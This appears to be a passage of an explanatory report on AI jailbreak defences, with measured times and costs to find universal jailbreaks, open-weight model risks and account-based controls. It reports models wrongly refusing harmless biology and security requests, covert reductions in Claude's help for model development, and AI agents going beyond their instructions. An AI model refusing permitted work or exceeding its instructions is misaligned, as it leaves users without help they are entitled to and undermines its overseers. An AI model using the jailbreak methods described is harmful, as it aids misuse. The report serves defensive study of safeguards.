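Bug bounties, such as the one that exposed a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers, partly make up for the lack of reports from users. OpenAI also had four private companies test Astra's safeguards. It told them which layer had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users cannot see. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

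OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. One part of this testing used about 200,000 hours of high-end chip time, equal to nearly 23 years on a single chip, just to run the model under attack. This spending fits the sixth prediction, that defenders will have to keep spending to limit how many attacks get through.

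### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured for several years how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes this as a 40-fold increase. At that time, AISI had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

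The improvement was also narrow. According to Davies, jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for requests related to biological weapons but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found that the effort required rose only for certain models and kinds of misuse. A model's capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the gains to the work that companies put into their safeguards.

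Attackers improved too. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed about six hours that spring to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. This is close to the 7 hours reported in 2025, but the models and probably the subjects were different, so the similarity is not evidence that progress had stopped.

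FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. The estimate assumes that the attacker uses the same software.

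| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cybersecurity alone, $58 for every subject tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | less than $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably more than $14,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 therefore resisted the attacks FAR.AI tested, but FAR.AI left some attacks out and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

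Resistance to jailbreaks has risen in some later models and fallen in others. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra resisted 91.5 percent without any guard, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, although half came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2, released in November, less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted its refusals, which fixed part of the problem.

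The cost of finding a jailbreak is only part of what an attacker pays. Roughly,

cost per harmful answer = (cost of finding the jailbreak + cost of replacing banned accounts) ÷ number of answers before the company blocks it.

Excluding the cost of accounts, a jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find and yields 1,000 answers costs $14 per answer. If the company notices and blocks it after 10 answers, each answer costs $1,400. A jailbreak that costs $58 to find and is blocked after 10 answers still costs only $5.80 per answer. Watching accounts and fixing weaknesses quickly can therefore make an attack much more expensive, unless the first jailbreak was very cheap to find.

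Seven hours may deter someone who is merely curious, but it is very little to a person prepared to spend months making a weapon. OpenAI argues that such a person would need repeated help tailored to each step, so a single answer that gets past one layer is less worrying. That argument depends on the company catching the person in time, and tests of how hard a jailbreak is to find don't measure how quickly a company would catch someone using one.

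### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls applies to a model with public weights, because anyone who runs it privately needs no account and can remove the guards and refusals. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI saw less progress in defending open-weight models.

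Open models are less capable than closed models, but the gap has narrowed. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models.

Restricting a capability in hosted models may therefore delay its wider spread by only a few months. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their cybersecurity safeguards turned off, broke into a simulated company network in which the designers had deliberately left no way in. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one with similar abilities could appear between January and April 2027. However, AISI measured that gap on less capable models,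 and developers may decide not to release the weights of one this powerful.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so attackers have less to unlock. AISI tested this on open models of proteins in October 2026. It worked well and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training could undo it.

Email never had quite this problem, because the recipient's filter still checks a message sent from a spammer's private server. When someone asks an open model for help, no company checks the request. The only checks come later, for example when a fraudster emails a victim or somebody orders DNA.

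### The cost to legitimate users

Stricter safeguards also block harmless work. OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's tests of biology requests, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9 percent of harmful requests, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 4.7 percent. In OpenAI's own biology test, Astra without safeguards wrongly refused 2.2 percent, twice the previous rate. These tests cover a sensitive subject, and OpenAI says that Astra refuses harmless requests less often overall.

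Security researchers have a particular problem because defending a system often requires attacking it. Without trusted access, Astra will rarely write the exploit a defender needs to prove a flaw is real. OpenAI admits that its safeguards cause more friction than it ultimately wants and can interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so it can also block harmless requests when the classifiers' results are uncertain. Anthropic has published a list of what its classifiers should and should not stop, so users at least know what to expect.

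Users may not notice some restrictions. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of measures that make Claude less helpful for developing advanced language models. Anthropic replies that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models, and that relying on the terms alone would favour those most willing to break them. But a researcher who gets poor help without knowing why cannot appeal or choose another tool.

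Account review also reduces privacy. A company has to connect a user's conversations to find a pattern in them, and its employees sometimes read them. Mail services check every message too, but people often tell a chatbot things they would not put in an email. OpenAI says it tries to balance safety with privacy and other civil liberties, and it has kept its promise to some customers not to store their data.

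One of OpenAI's systems looks for AI agents that go beyond their instructions. When requests arrive without a conversation identifier, the system can check each one but cannot connect them, which can limit what OpenAI detects. A system that looked for misuse by people would have the same difficulty.

Access tiers treat users unequally. An established laboratory can prove its identity more easily than an independent researcher can, and OpenAI restricts access in countries it considers high-risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features at first. Futurum Group points out that the models most businesses can buy are now deliberately kept a step behind the best ones. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and presents trusted access as the remedy for legitimate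 users it wrongly restricts. It plans to admit more of them in stages.

### An interim stage

The fifth prediction has largely come true for biology and cybersecurity at the companies that have described their defences. These companies still scan individual conversations, as mail services still scan the text of messages, but what a user can do increasingly depends on the account. There is much less evidence that the prediction has come true for other kinds of misuse. The 10 minutes AISI needed for those suggests that companies have put less into preventing them.

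The sixth prediction is harder to judge. Google can estimate what share of spam reaches its users, but AI companies mostly publish test results, which measure how much effort a jailbreak takes but not what share of harmful requests succeed in ordinary use. That share may be small at the best-defended companies, but it has not been steady. The time needed to find a jailbreak rose 40-fold in six months, and GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak than its predecessor.

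Good defences at one company also protect people less than they do in email. Gmail protects its users even if other mail services have poor filters, because a spammer who wants to reach a Gmail address has to get past Gmail's filters. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can choose any sufficiently capable model, and the victim has no control over that choice. FAR.AI therefore argues that security depends heavily on the weakest of the leading models.

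Hosted models seem to be at an interim stage, like email in the mid-2000s, when blacklists and reputation were already useful but spammers could still find many poorly protected routes. Their defences could become more stable fairly soon, since FAR.AI found that other companies already had a working defence against every weakness it discovered. Open models are not heading towards the same stability, because their developers cannot ban users or repair copies already downloaded.
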